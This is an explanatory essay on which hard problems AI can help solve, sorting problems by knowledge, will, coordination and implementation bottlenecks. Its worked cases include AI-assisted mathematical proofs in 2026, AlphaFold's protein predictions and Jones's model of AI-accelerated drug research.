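# Knowledge and coordination bottlenecks: which hard problems AI can help to solve

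## What limits a hard problem, and when more intelligence helps

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued that machines more intelligent than people would solve most of the problems that people have not. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not at least help to solve, and named disease, poverty and environmental destruction among those it could. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, foresees "an era of radical abundance", a forecast that Lindsay reports with some suspicion in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*.

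Critics reply that intelligence is not what is lacking. In The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008), the writer Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the view they oppose, that clever enough thinking will solve a problem. His criticism is mostly about science, where experiments take time. Fukuyama's *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (2025) extends it to construction and politics.

In the newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith notes that in 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years, while people still drove to work and collected their pay much as before. Smith reports two explanations for why daily life has changed so little. Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions outside the machines. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, suspects that intelligence itself has a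 ceiling, which clever people with good tools may already be close to. A quiet year or two is consistent with both explanations, and also with large effects simply taking longer to arrive. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never passed three percent a year, even with steam, electricity and computers. This longer record favours frictions, but only slightly, because none of those inventions could do research.

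Bostrom's claim is also more modest than it sounds. Even a small contribution would satisfy "at least help", and the superintelligence that ends poverty in the paper has advanced nanotechnology, so it can already act on the physical world. Nearly everyone in this dispute agrees that more intelligence would be of some use. They disagree about how much it would help with a given problem, which depends on what limits progress on that problem.

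### Four limits, and one leaking roof

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Four kinds matter here, and a block of four flats with a leaking roof illustrates all of them.

A problem has a knowledge bottleneck when nobody knows a workable solution. For example, water may be staining a top-floor ceiling, and no one can find where it gets in.

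Lack of will is a different problem, in which the people able to act do not want the result enough to do what it takes. Suppose a builder finds the hole and asks $12,000 to mend it, while each of the four owners values a dry roof at $2,000. Together they value the repair at only $8,000, so the roof goes on leaking, and discussion will not make the job worth its price to them. Most cases of this kind are more personal. *The hard problems for superintelligence*, an essay on problems that superintelligence would barely affect, lists diet, exercise and smoking, where information alone rarely changes what people do.

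If each owner instead values a dry roof at $6,000, splitting the $12,000 repair equally would leave everyone $3,000 better off, but no owner will spend $12,000 alone to gain $6,000. This is a coordination bottleneck: several parties would gain by acting together, but each lacks a reason to do its part or assurance that the others will do theirs. Each owner would do best if the other three paid $4,000 each for the repair, which economists call free riding. In both cases the roof stays wet because nobody repairs it, but a fair contract would solve the problem only in the second.

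Finally, the owners may agree and set aside the money, but find that no roofer is free before spring and that the city needs two months to issue a scaffolding permit. This is an implementation bottleneck, a limit on carrying out a known and accepted solution. It can come from a lack of money, permits, skilled staff, factories or capable institutions.

### Knowledge from reasoning and knowledge from observation

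Some missing knowledge can be worked out from known facts, while some requires new observations, and the difference matters for AI. Someone with the building's drawings, the position of the stain and a note of which winds bring the drip might work out where the hole in the roof is without leaving the kitchen. Without the drawings, someone has to go up in the rain and look. The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, describes human knowledge as sparse facts with reasoning filling the gaps between them. He argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps faster and better, but "it doesn't produce new facts".

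Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers the gene-editing technique CRISPR as an example of a gap that reasoning might have closed sooner. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that biologists had known of CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could turn it into a general editing tool. In fact, biologists had only noticed the odd repeated sequences in the 1980s, and no experiment confirmed that bacteria use them against viruses until 2007. The 25-year delay included both missed connections and laboratory work that no one could have skipped.

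In particle physics, by contrast, physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei, who heads an AI company, doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Kelly, a critic of AI prophecy, had reached a similar conclusion sixteen years earlier, arguing that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider.

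Some outcomes are unpredictable even with the best reasoning and every feasible observation. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by three weeks, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by six. The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Noahpinion, think that much of social life has a high "irreducible error" of this general kind. They make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

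Smith is less sure that people have learned all they can from the existing facts. Linguists looked for simple laws of human communication for decades without much success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone finding such laws. Smith uses the term "cloud laws" for patterns that are too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain, but that a machine can use because it can hold enormous amounts of data at once. If plasma or economies also follow cloud laws, data that people think they have exhausted may still contain answers. This is conjecture, since language is the only clear example so far.

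### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it while the other inputs stay the same. An air force with ten planes and ten pilots gains nothing by hiring an eleventh pilot, even though pilots are essential. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence, by which he means a general ability to solve problems, and asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and on what timescale.

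The essay assumes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies, which Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects the extreme view that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days, because hardware takes time to build and biological experiments take time to run. He also rejects the opposite extreme, that data or social factors already limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. His only argument against this second view is that a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress on hundreds of scientific and even social problems, provided they could act in the world as well as analyse it. That argument appeals to experience, and readers with different experience may not accept it.

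What remains is a list of five factors that limit intelligence or complement it. They cut across the four limits above.

| Limiting factor | Examples from Amodei | Corresponding limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate; many experiments have to follow one another | Knowledge that needs observation; implementation, where hardware takes time to build |
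| Need for data | Too few accelerator results to choose between theories in particle physics | Knowledge that needs observation |
| Intrinsic complexity | The three-body problem | Knowledge that is largely out of reach |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Will, coordination or implementation |
| Physical laws | The speed of light; the minimum energy needed to erase a bit | None of the four: a boundary on what any solution can be |

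Most of the disagreement is about the fourth row, which groups problems that have quite different remedies. A patient who will not change a habit and a government that will not act before its neighbours do are both "constraints from humans", but a cheaper treatment might persuade the patient, whereas the government is waiting for a treaty.

Amodei argues that the other factors on the list heavily limit intelligence at first, but that over time people and machines use it to find ways around all of them except physical laws. Malaria is one of the essay's better examples. Eradication is hard partly because health workers must treat people each time they catch the disease. A vaccine that people need only once would greatly reduce the demand on existing clinics and roads, so new knowledge would ease an implementation bottleneck.

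Amodei's readers disagree about how fast this happens. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, because he saw human imperfections and existing institutions and laws as tighter constraints than Amodei does. In a later talk, *Human life in a post AGI world*, Cowen said more bluntly, "The human bottlenecks are slow." A contributor to the forum LessWrong took the opposite side in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asking how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks. None of the three offers a measurement. The LessWrong point is fair, but even if no one can prove that a way around is impossible, we still don't know when one will be found.

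"More intelligence" can mean a deeper thinker or more thinkers, which complicates all of these positions. Smith argues that having more thinkers may matter more, since anyone with enough computing power can run more copies of an AI. If a permit office is slow because it has only three trained clerks, a few hundred digital clerks of ordinary competence might clear the backlog, provided the law allows it. Some implementation bottlenecks are shortages of ordinary skilled thought, and AI may resolve these sooner than it solves some scientific mysteries.

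### Five questions for finding the limit

Development economists faced a similar problem when they asked why a particular poor country was not growing. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) arranges the possible causes as a decision tree and discusses what evidence would justify moving down each branch. The five questions below take a similar approach to hard problems in general. They are a rough tool and do not come from any paper.

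To test whether knowledge is the bottleneck, we can ask what would change if somebody published a correct answer tomorrow, for free. If the location of the hole appeared on the noticeboard and the owners had it mended within a week, knowledge was the bottleneck. If nothing happened, knowledge was not the bottleneck, or not the only one. "Answer" here should mean a treatment, a design or a proof, and not a method for getting everyone to accept it, because otherwise almost any problem could be described as ignorance of how to persuade people. AI might supply such a method too, but *The hard problems for superintelligence* warns that machines with superhuman powers of persuasion could make even stubborn problems solvable in deeply unsafe ways.

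Some knowledge is also hard to publish. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be one millimetre tall. According to Smith, no one can write down how to make them, because the skill is made up of countless small tricks spread across many employees, some of whom don't know they are using them, so a rival could read everything in print and still fail. Smith thinks AI could help by recording what workers do and testing small changes quickly, which takes speed and patience with data more than brilliance.

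*Has anyone with the same knowledge already succeeded?* If so, those who failed probably lack something other than knowledge, though the main exception is tacit skill like that at Zeiss. But people can interpret the same success in opposite ways. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the last decades of the twentieth century. Amodei takes this as a sign that greater intelligence can greatly improve economic decisions, so AI advisers could help repeat that growth. A sceptic would say that the policies behind it have been known for decades and that governments elsewhere have been unwilling or unable to adopt them. Settling the disagreement would require knowing whether the countries that failed made bad choices or had no better options.

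*Who must act, and would each gain by acting alone?* The answer distinguishes a lack of will from a coordination bottleneck. If one person can act and keep the whole benefit, as a smoker can by quitting, there is nobody to coordinate with. If each party would gain only if the others also acted, making any one of them more enthusiastic achieves little. A party that would gain by acting alone and wants to act, but still doesn't, is probably short of money, staff or permission.

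Faster thinking helps most where wrong answers can be detected quickly. Sosin puts coding and mathematics in this class, and a programmer can often test an idea in seconds. Experiments on animals can take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, contrasts the great advances against disease over two centuries with the little progress in how to educate children. Slow and unclear feedback may be part of the reason, since the full effect of schooling appears only in adult life, mixed with the effects of everything else that has happened to the person.

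Work piles up in front of a bottleneck, so a queue often shows where the bottleneck is. According to *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), an essay on software, writing code used to take longer than reviewing it. AI has sped up the writing, and the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. But queues form only where somebody has started work, so a factory that nobody has paid for will not have one.

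### Why the binding limit moves

Suppose a project takes ten years: four of research, three of testing, and three of reaching agreement and building. Each stage has to finish before the next begins, and AI speeds up some of them.

| What changes | Years needed | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Research becomes ten times as fast | 6.4 | 1.56 |
| Research becomes instant | 6 | 1.67 |
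| Research becomes instant and testing takes half as long | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Research and testing both become instant | 3 | 3.33 |

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If the work that takes up a share *s* of the total time becomes *k* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. When *s* is 0.4, the whole can become at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast, however large *k* is. The second row already shows most of that gain. Making research instantaneous instead of ten times as fast saves less than five more months.

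Research was the longest stage at first. Once it is instant, testing and agreement each take half of the remaining time, and once testing shrinks to a year and a half, agreement and building take two-thirds. Their share grows because the other stages have become shorter, not because the politics or construction has become harder. Further improvement in research then saves no time. An estimate of AI's value based on today's bottleneck can therefore mislead in either direction. The first gains may be large and the later ones small, or the first may look disappointing until someone deals with the next stage.

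The arithmetic treats the stages as independent, but in real projects they interact. Better research can produce a design that is easier to test or cheaper to build. If better research also cut the time for agreement and building from three years to one, the project in the fourth row would take two and a half years and run four times as fast. This is a small example of Amodei's way around the other factors, and it depends on what kind of answer the researchers find as well as how soon they find it.

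A single problem can therefore have several limits at once, and easing one may change the nature of another. The four owners who value a dry roof at $2,000 each will not pay $12,000 for a repair worth $8,000 to them together, so their limit is lack of will. If a chemist invents a sealant that cuts the price to $6,000, the repair is worth more to them than it costs, and they have a coordination problem instead. At $1,500, any one of them would gain by paying for the whole job alone.

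## Mathematical proofs and protein structures: problems held up by missing knowledge

Problems in pure mathematics come about as close as any to being held up only by missing knowledge. A proof needs no permit, construction crew or factory, and nobody has to agree to it beforehand. If only reasoning is missing, much better reasoning should produce answers quickly, as it did in the autumn of 2026.

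### Three open problems in three months

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether part of it can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September the AI company OpenAI proved that part of a flow can reach infinite speed in this way. Smithsonian magazine describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward while stretching like spaghetti. The effort began on 1 September, a week before the announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that about 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, worked for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

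In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some problems are for computers. It concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of rules such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ steps, about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Better methods had cut this to roughly 1.31ⁿ, or 500 billion, but each extra switch still multiplied the work by a fixed factor. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that there is some fixed *c* above zero for which the hardest puzzles need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, whatever the method.

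The refutation appeared on 26 October in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a computer-checkable proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal version of its model Claude had found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

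The Riemann hypothesis is much older. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to nearly all complex numbers *s*. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is one half. The conjecture matters because the zeros determine how primes are spread among the whole numbers. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and the standard formula overestimates that count by 1,701. If the hypothesis holds, the formula's error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted.

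In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, kept working with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, which runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November.

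The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a root repeats, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge saw how two ideas from a toy version of the problem might combine and steered the search towards a setting where they could. These ideas led Alpöge and Claude to consider chaining together operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain length of √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

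### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. Volunteers had certified it by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks.

Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same exported file. Two independent tools then compared the theorem in the code with Mathlib's statement, in case the code proved something easier. Finally, several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the exported proof. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

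None of this required anyone to understand the argument. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's explanatory note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Masullo considers it far from ready.

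Easy checking also makes proofs easier to find. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at some problem succeeds, and an AI makes 5,000 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is above 99%, and a perfect checker will identify it. A checker that also accepts 1% of wrong answers would pass about 50 bad proofs along with five good ones, so a proof chosen at random from those would be correct about one time in eleven. Real attempts often share the same mistake, so repetition is less useful than in this example. Still, even a small chance of success is very useful when failures are easy to recognise, but much of AI safety research has no such test.

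### New ideas or more attempts

A successful proof shows that reasoning was missing, but the problem may have needed brilliance or simply more expert time. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing tools, though applying them to this problem seems to have been new. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people made limited progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suggests in another Scientific American article that a problem can stay unsolved because its reputation for difficulty keeps people away. In cases like these, an AI helps by working for a week on an unpromising idea that people were unwilling to spend time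 on.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way, because mathematicians had wanted to prove it for 167 years. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Nobody can yet say whether Alpöge's proof contains a new type of mathematics, because it is so long and rough.

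AI companies announce the problems their models solve, but outsiders rarely learn how many they tried, so the successes may be cherry-picked. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, who points out that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but it does not show how far the same ability extends outside mathematics. Williams allows that the ability may not extend much beyond abstract fields like maths and coding.

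### Predicting the shape of a protein

In biology, reasoning about the shapes of proteins had to start from an enormous number of measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of 20 common kinds, and most proteins fold into a particular shape that largely determines what they do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape usually means growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, which can take months or years.

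In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and colleagues showed that an unfolded enzyme could regain its shape by itself in a test tube. Its amino acid sequence seemed to contain enough information to determine its shape, but for decades nobody could reliably compute a protein's shape from its sequence. If each link in a 100-link chain could take just three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes to consider.

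DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. Given a new sequence, AlphaFold first searches for related sequences in other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing the related sequences can suggest which parts lie close together. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns it learned from known structures to predict the atoms' coordinates, then refines the prediction by processing it several more times.

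The decisive test came in 2020 at CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured or are about to measure but have not published, so entrants must predict them without seeing the answers. The main score is the percentage of amino acids a prediction places correctly, averaged over four tolerances from one to eight ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with laboratory measurement. On the hardest class of proteins its median was 87, up from a best of below 60 two years earlier.

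DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had released about 200 million predicted protein structures by 2022. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. As of 2026, biologists routinely look up or compute the shape of a single, well-folded protein chain. Research has moved on to proteins that change shape as they work, and to how antibodies and drugs bind to them.

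### The archive that laboratories agreed to fill

Lean can check a proof, and a laboratory can check a predicted structure by measuring the real one. In both fields, researchers either had the data they needed or could work without it, and no government or rival could stop them by refusing to take part. These conditions explain much of the speed of progress. AlphaFold did depend on other people's cooperation, but that had happened decades earlier.

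A crystallographer who deposited a structure in the archive gave competitors the benefit of years of work and got little in return, so in the 1980s many published their conclusions but kept the coordinates to themselves. Every laboratory would have gained from a full archive, but each had a reason to leave the depositing to others. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography called on authors to deposit their data, but let them withhold the coordinates for up to a year. Over the following decade, journals and funders made deposit a condition of publication and grants, and leading journals ended the delay, so a laboratory that wanted to publish had its own reason to share.

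At a common estimate of about $100,000 per structure, measuring 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion. DeepMind could hardly have produced that data itself. A cleverer system might have needed less of it. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 proteins from physical forces. However, those proteins were unusually small and quick to fold, and the researchers still needed measured structures to check the simulations.

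Mathematics, too, relied on work that people had already done. Alpöge's code builds on Mathlib, which volunteers had assembled over years, and Claude learned from what mathematicians had published. Quanta Magazine quotes Tim Gowers as noting that OpenAI's model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the Erdős conjecture. So it would be more accurate to say that nobody's consent was still needed by the time AI arrived, because people had already contributed this work.

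Mathematics, which has lacked only knowledge, could also develop a coordination problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge were working on a rival Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI announced its own, and a dispute followed over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The Next Web reports that OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how the company's work began. According to Axios, the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If researchers decide they can't, they will have a reason to share less.

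### From an answer to a use

Number theorists benefited immediately from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld assumed the hypothesis to derive an exact limit on the error in the prime-counting formula, and that limit is now a theorem. The proof does not affect online security. As MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains, RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering particular large primes from their product, and a sharper estimate of how many primes exist does not help find them.

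The October refutation removed support from many results in computer science, because researchers had often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that a problem is hard. The refutation does not by itself make any program faster, since it concerns how the work grows as puzzles get very large. A method whose work grows more slowly can still be slower than existing software on every puzzle that anyone wants to solve. Engineers would have to find a version that is faster at useful sizes.

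Other mathematicians also want to understand the Riemann proof so that they can use its ideas elsewhere. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This seems too strong, because a certificate is enough for anyone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true. But understanding the proof is the next bottleneck, as OpenAI more or less concedes by calling its October manuscripts "raw research data" and asking outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. AI may well speed up the explaining too, but it cannot shorten the minimum two-year wait after publication that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires, along with general acceptance, before it awards the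 $1 million prize.

A protein structure takes more work to put to use than most theorems do. Chemists can use it to see where a drug might attach, but they still have to find a molecule that attaches there, reaches the right tissue and does no serious harm. Even an AI-designed drug needs trials to show whether blocking that protein helps patients.

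## New medicines: how experiments limit a faster researcher

Drug researchers have to learn much of what they need from cells, animals and patients, and working faster doesn't make these respond sooner. Even so, Amodei argues that biology's main shortage is of talented researchers, and he expects powerful AI to produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress in 5 to 10 years.

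He argues from the history of biology. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same people often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries came years later than they could have, with CRISPR as his main example, and many began as small projects that nobody thought promising. Since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, a large population of AI researchers could pursue hundreds at once.

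This is good evidence that talent matters, though some of it has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money, better students and earlier access to new equipment, all of which make a second discovery more likely. Amodei also notes that promising work can wait years for support from other scientists, as the work behind mRNA vaccines did. In that case a capable person already had the idea but lacked somebody willing to pay for it.

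Amodei does not expect a hundredfold speed-up, because researchers have to repeat experiments a minimum number of times to learn things nobody could have deduced. He imagines a great many experiments running in parallel, each taking about as long as it does now.

### Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that turns Amodei's question about the marginal return to intelligence into arithmetic. Research in the model is a set of tasks, such as choosing a protein to attack, making a compound and testing it in mice. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers, do a share γ of the tasks, and people do the rest. A second quantity, *M*, is the average productivity of the machines at their tasks. The third, θ, sets how much a weak task holds back the whole. If *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are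 the outputs of *n* equally important tasks, the rate of progress is proportional to

[(*r*₁ᶿ + *r*₂ᶿ + … + *r*ₙᶿ) / *n*]^(1/θ)

This is a kind of average. When θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so very good work on one task makes up for poor work on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. Suppose there are two tasks, each with an output of 1, and one of them improves without limit. The ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never passes 2. Amdahl's law, the rule for projects with several stages, also uses the harmonic mean.

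A laboratory in the model divides a fixed budget among the tasks to get the most progress. About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on labour, so Jones usually sets the machine share of spending, *s*, at one-third. If θ is −1 and every machine becomes infinitely productive, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)² = 1/(2/3)² = 2.25.

The square comes from two equal gains. When θ is −1, tasks that take a third of the spending also cause a third of the delay, so removing that delay makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then move its machine budget to the human tasks, which gives them 1.5 times as much money and makes research 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast overall.

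But AI will not make a centrifuge or a building infinitely productive. If AI does only half the machine tasks, it frees one-sixth of the spending instead of one-third, and the ceiling drops to 1/(5/6)², or 1.44.

The ceiling rises much higher when AI also takes over work that people do now. If people keep a share ρ of their present tasks and all the machines are infinitely productive, progress becomes 1/(ρ(1 − *s*))² times as fast. The ceiling is 4 when 25% of human tasks are automated (ρ = 0.75) and 225 when 90% are automated (ρ = 0.1). Jones gives the figures 2.25, 1.44, 4 and 225, and the other figures in this table follow from the same assumptions.

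| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if all machine tasks become infinitely productive | Ceiling if only half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No ceiling | 36 |

Automating more tasks matters more here than improving the machines at the tasks they already do, because the tasks that nobody has sped up soon account for nearly all the delay. Machines 100 times as productive as today's already make research 2.04 times as fast, so infinitely productive ones would increase its speed by only about another tenth, to a ceiling of 2.25 times. Also automating a quarter of the tasks humans still do would raise that ceiling to 4 times.

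Very large gains, though, require machines that can do a wide range of tasks and also do them well. Jones considers machines that do half the tasks for a third of the spending, which makes them four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over all the remaining tasks without getting any better, research would again be only 2.25 times as fast.

Amodei's tenfold speed-up is therefore possible in the model, but AI would have to take over at least 53% of the human tasks if every machine became infinitely productive, or 78% if half the machine tasks did not improve. Amodei has a broad role for AI in mind. He describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, and he calls it a common misconception that he means a tool for analysing data. He and Jones disagree mainly about how much of the work AI will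 remain unable to do.

### How far to trust the model

Nobody has measured θ for AI. Jones uses −1, which is roughly the value that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found for the median field when they compared teams of people across hundreds of fields. A slow experiment may hold back an AI more or less than a weak colleague holds back a team.

The value of θ affects some results much more than others. The ceiling on the gain from doing the existing machine tasks extremely well, 2.25, becomes 3.4 if θ is −0.5 and 1.8 if θ is −2. The ceiling on the gain from automating nearly everything, 225, becomes 3,375 if θ is −0.5 and 58 if θ is −2. So the first gain is modest across this range, while the second is large but very uncertain.

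History gives some support for a low θ. Jones points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not learned how the economy works a million times faster. AlphaFold made one important task enormously faster, but drug design as a whole has not sped up as much.

The model also holds wages and prices fixed, which Jones considers a reasonable start because research is only about 3% of the economy. But if every laboratory starts using AI researchers at the same time, greater demand for mice, microscopes and trial patients will make them more expensive, and a given budget will pay for fewer experiments. The model also overstates how much spending can speed up research, because it assumes that doubling the spending on a task doubles its output. A drug company can pay to run two trials at once, but it can't pay to complete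 three years of follow-up in one year.

The model covers discovery but not adoption. Amodei thinks this matters less in medicine than elsewhere, because doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist. Some drugs still spread slowly. Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill on sale since 2022, earned $291 million last year, although its maker had expected a blockbuster, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

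Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, and assume that each needs the other. If physical resources stay the same, the return to extra intelligence levels off however fast AI improves. They call this intelligence saturation.

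Drug trials suggest roughly where the gains might level off. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, according to Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Choosing drugs perfectly would raise that to 100%, so the same number of candidates would yield about ten times as many medicines. Testing them would cost more, since every candidate would go on to the later, larger trials. After that, better choices would add nothing unless somebody tested more drugs.

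Kording and Marinescu borrowed a figure for how easily manufacturers replace labour with machines, and did not measure how well intelligence can replace physical work. They acknowledge that output can keep growing as AI improves if intelligence and physical work can readily replace each other.

Amodei expects some replacement of this kind in biology. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build a simulation good enough to make some experiments unnecessary. This is a serious reply because such methods would change which tasks research needs, as well as how fast researchers do them. But researchers would first have to check a new simulation against results from the slow method it is meant to replace.

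### How AI-designed drugs have fared in trials

A drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, and takes one to four years. The company can then apply for approval from a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

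*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, an analysis by the Boston Consulting Group, gave the first success rates for drugs from companies built around AI. The industry averages below come from several sources with slightly different counting methods.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | Industry average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–90% | 40–65% |
| 2 | About 40% | 29% to about 40% |
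| 3 | Too few to give a rate | About 58% |

The Phase 1 result is encouraging. Whether the Phase 2 result is better than usual depends on which average it is compared with. The Boston Consulting Group considers it ordinary, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with a 29% average from the data company PitchBook. PitchBook also counted only ten completed trials, and four successes in ten would be consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%.

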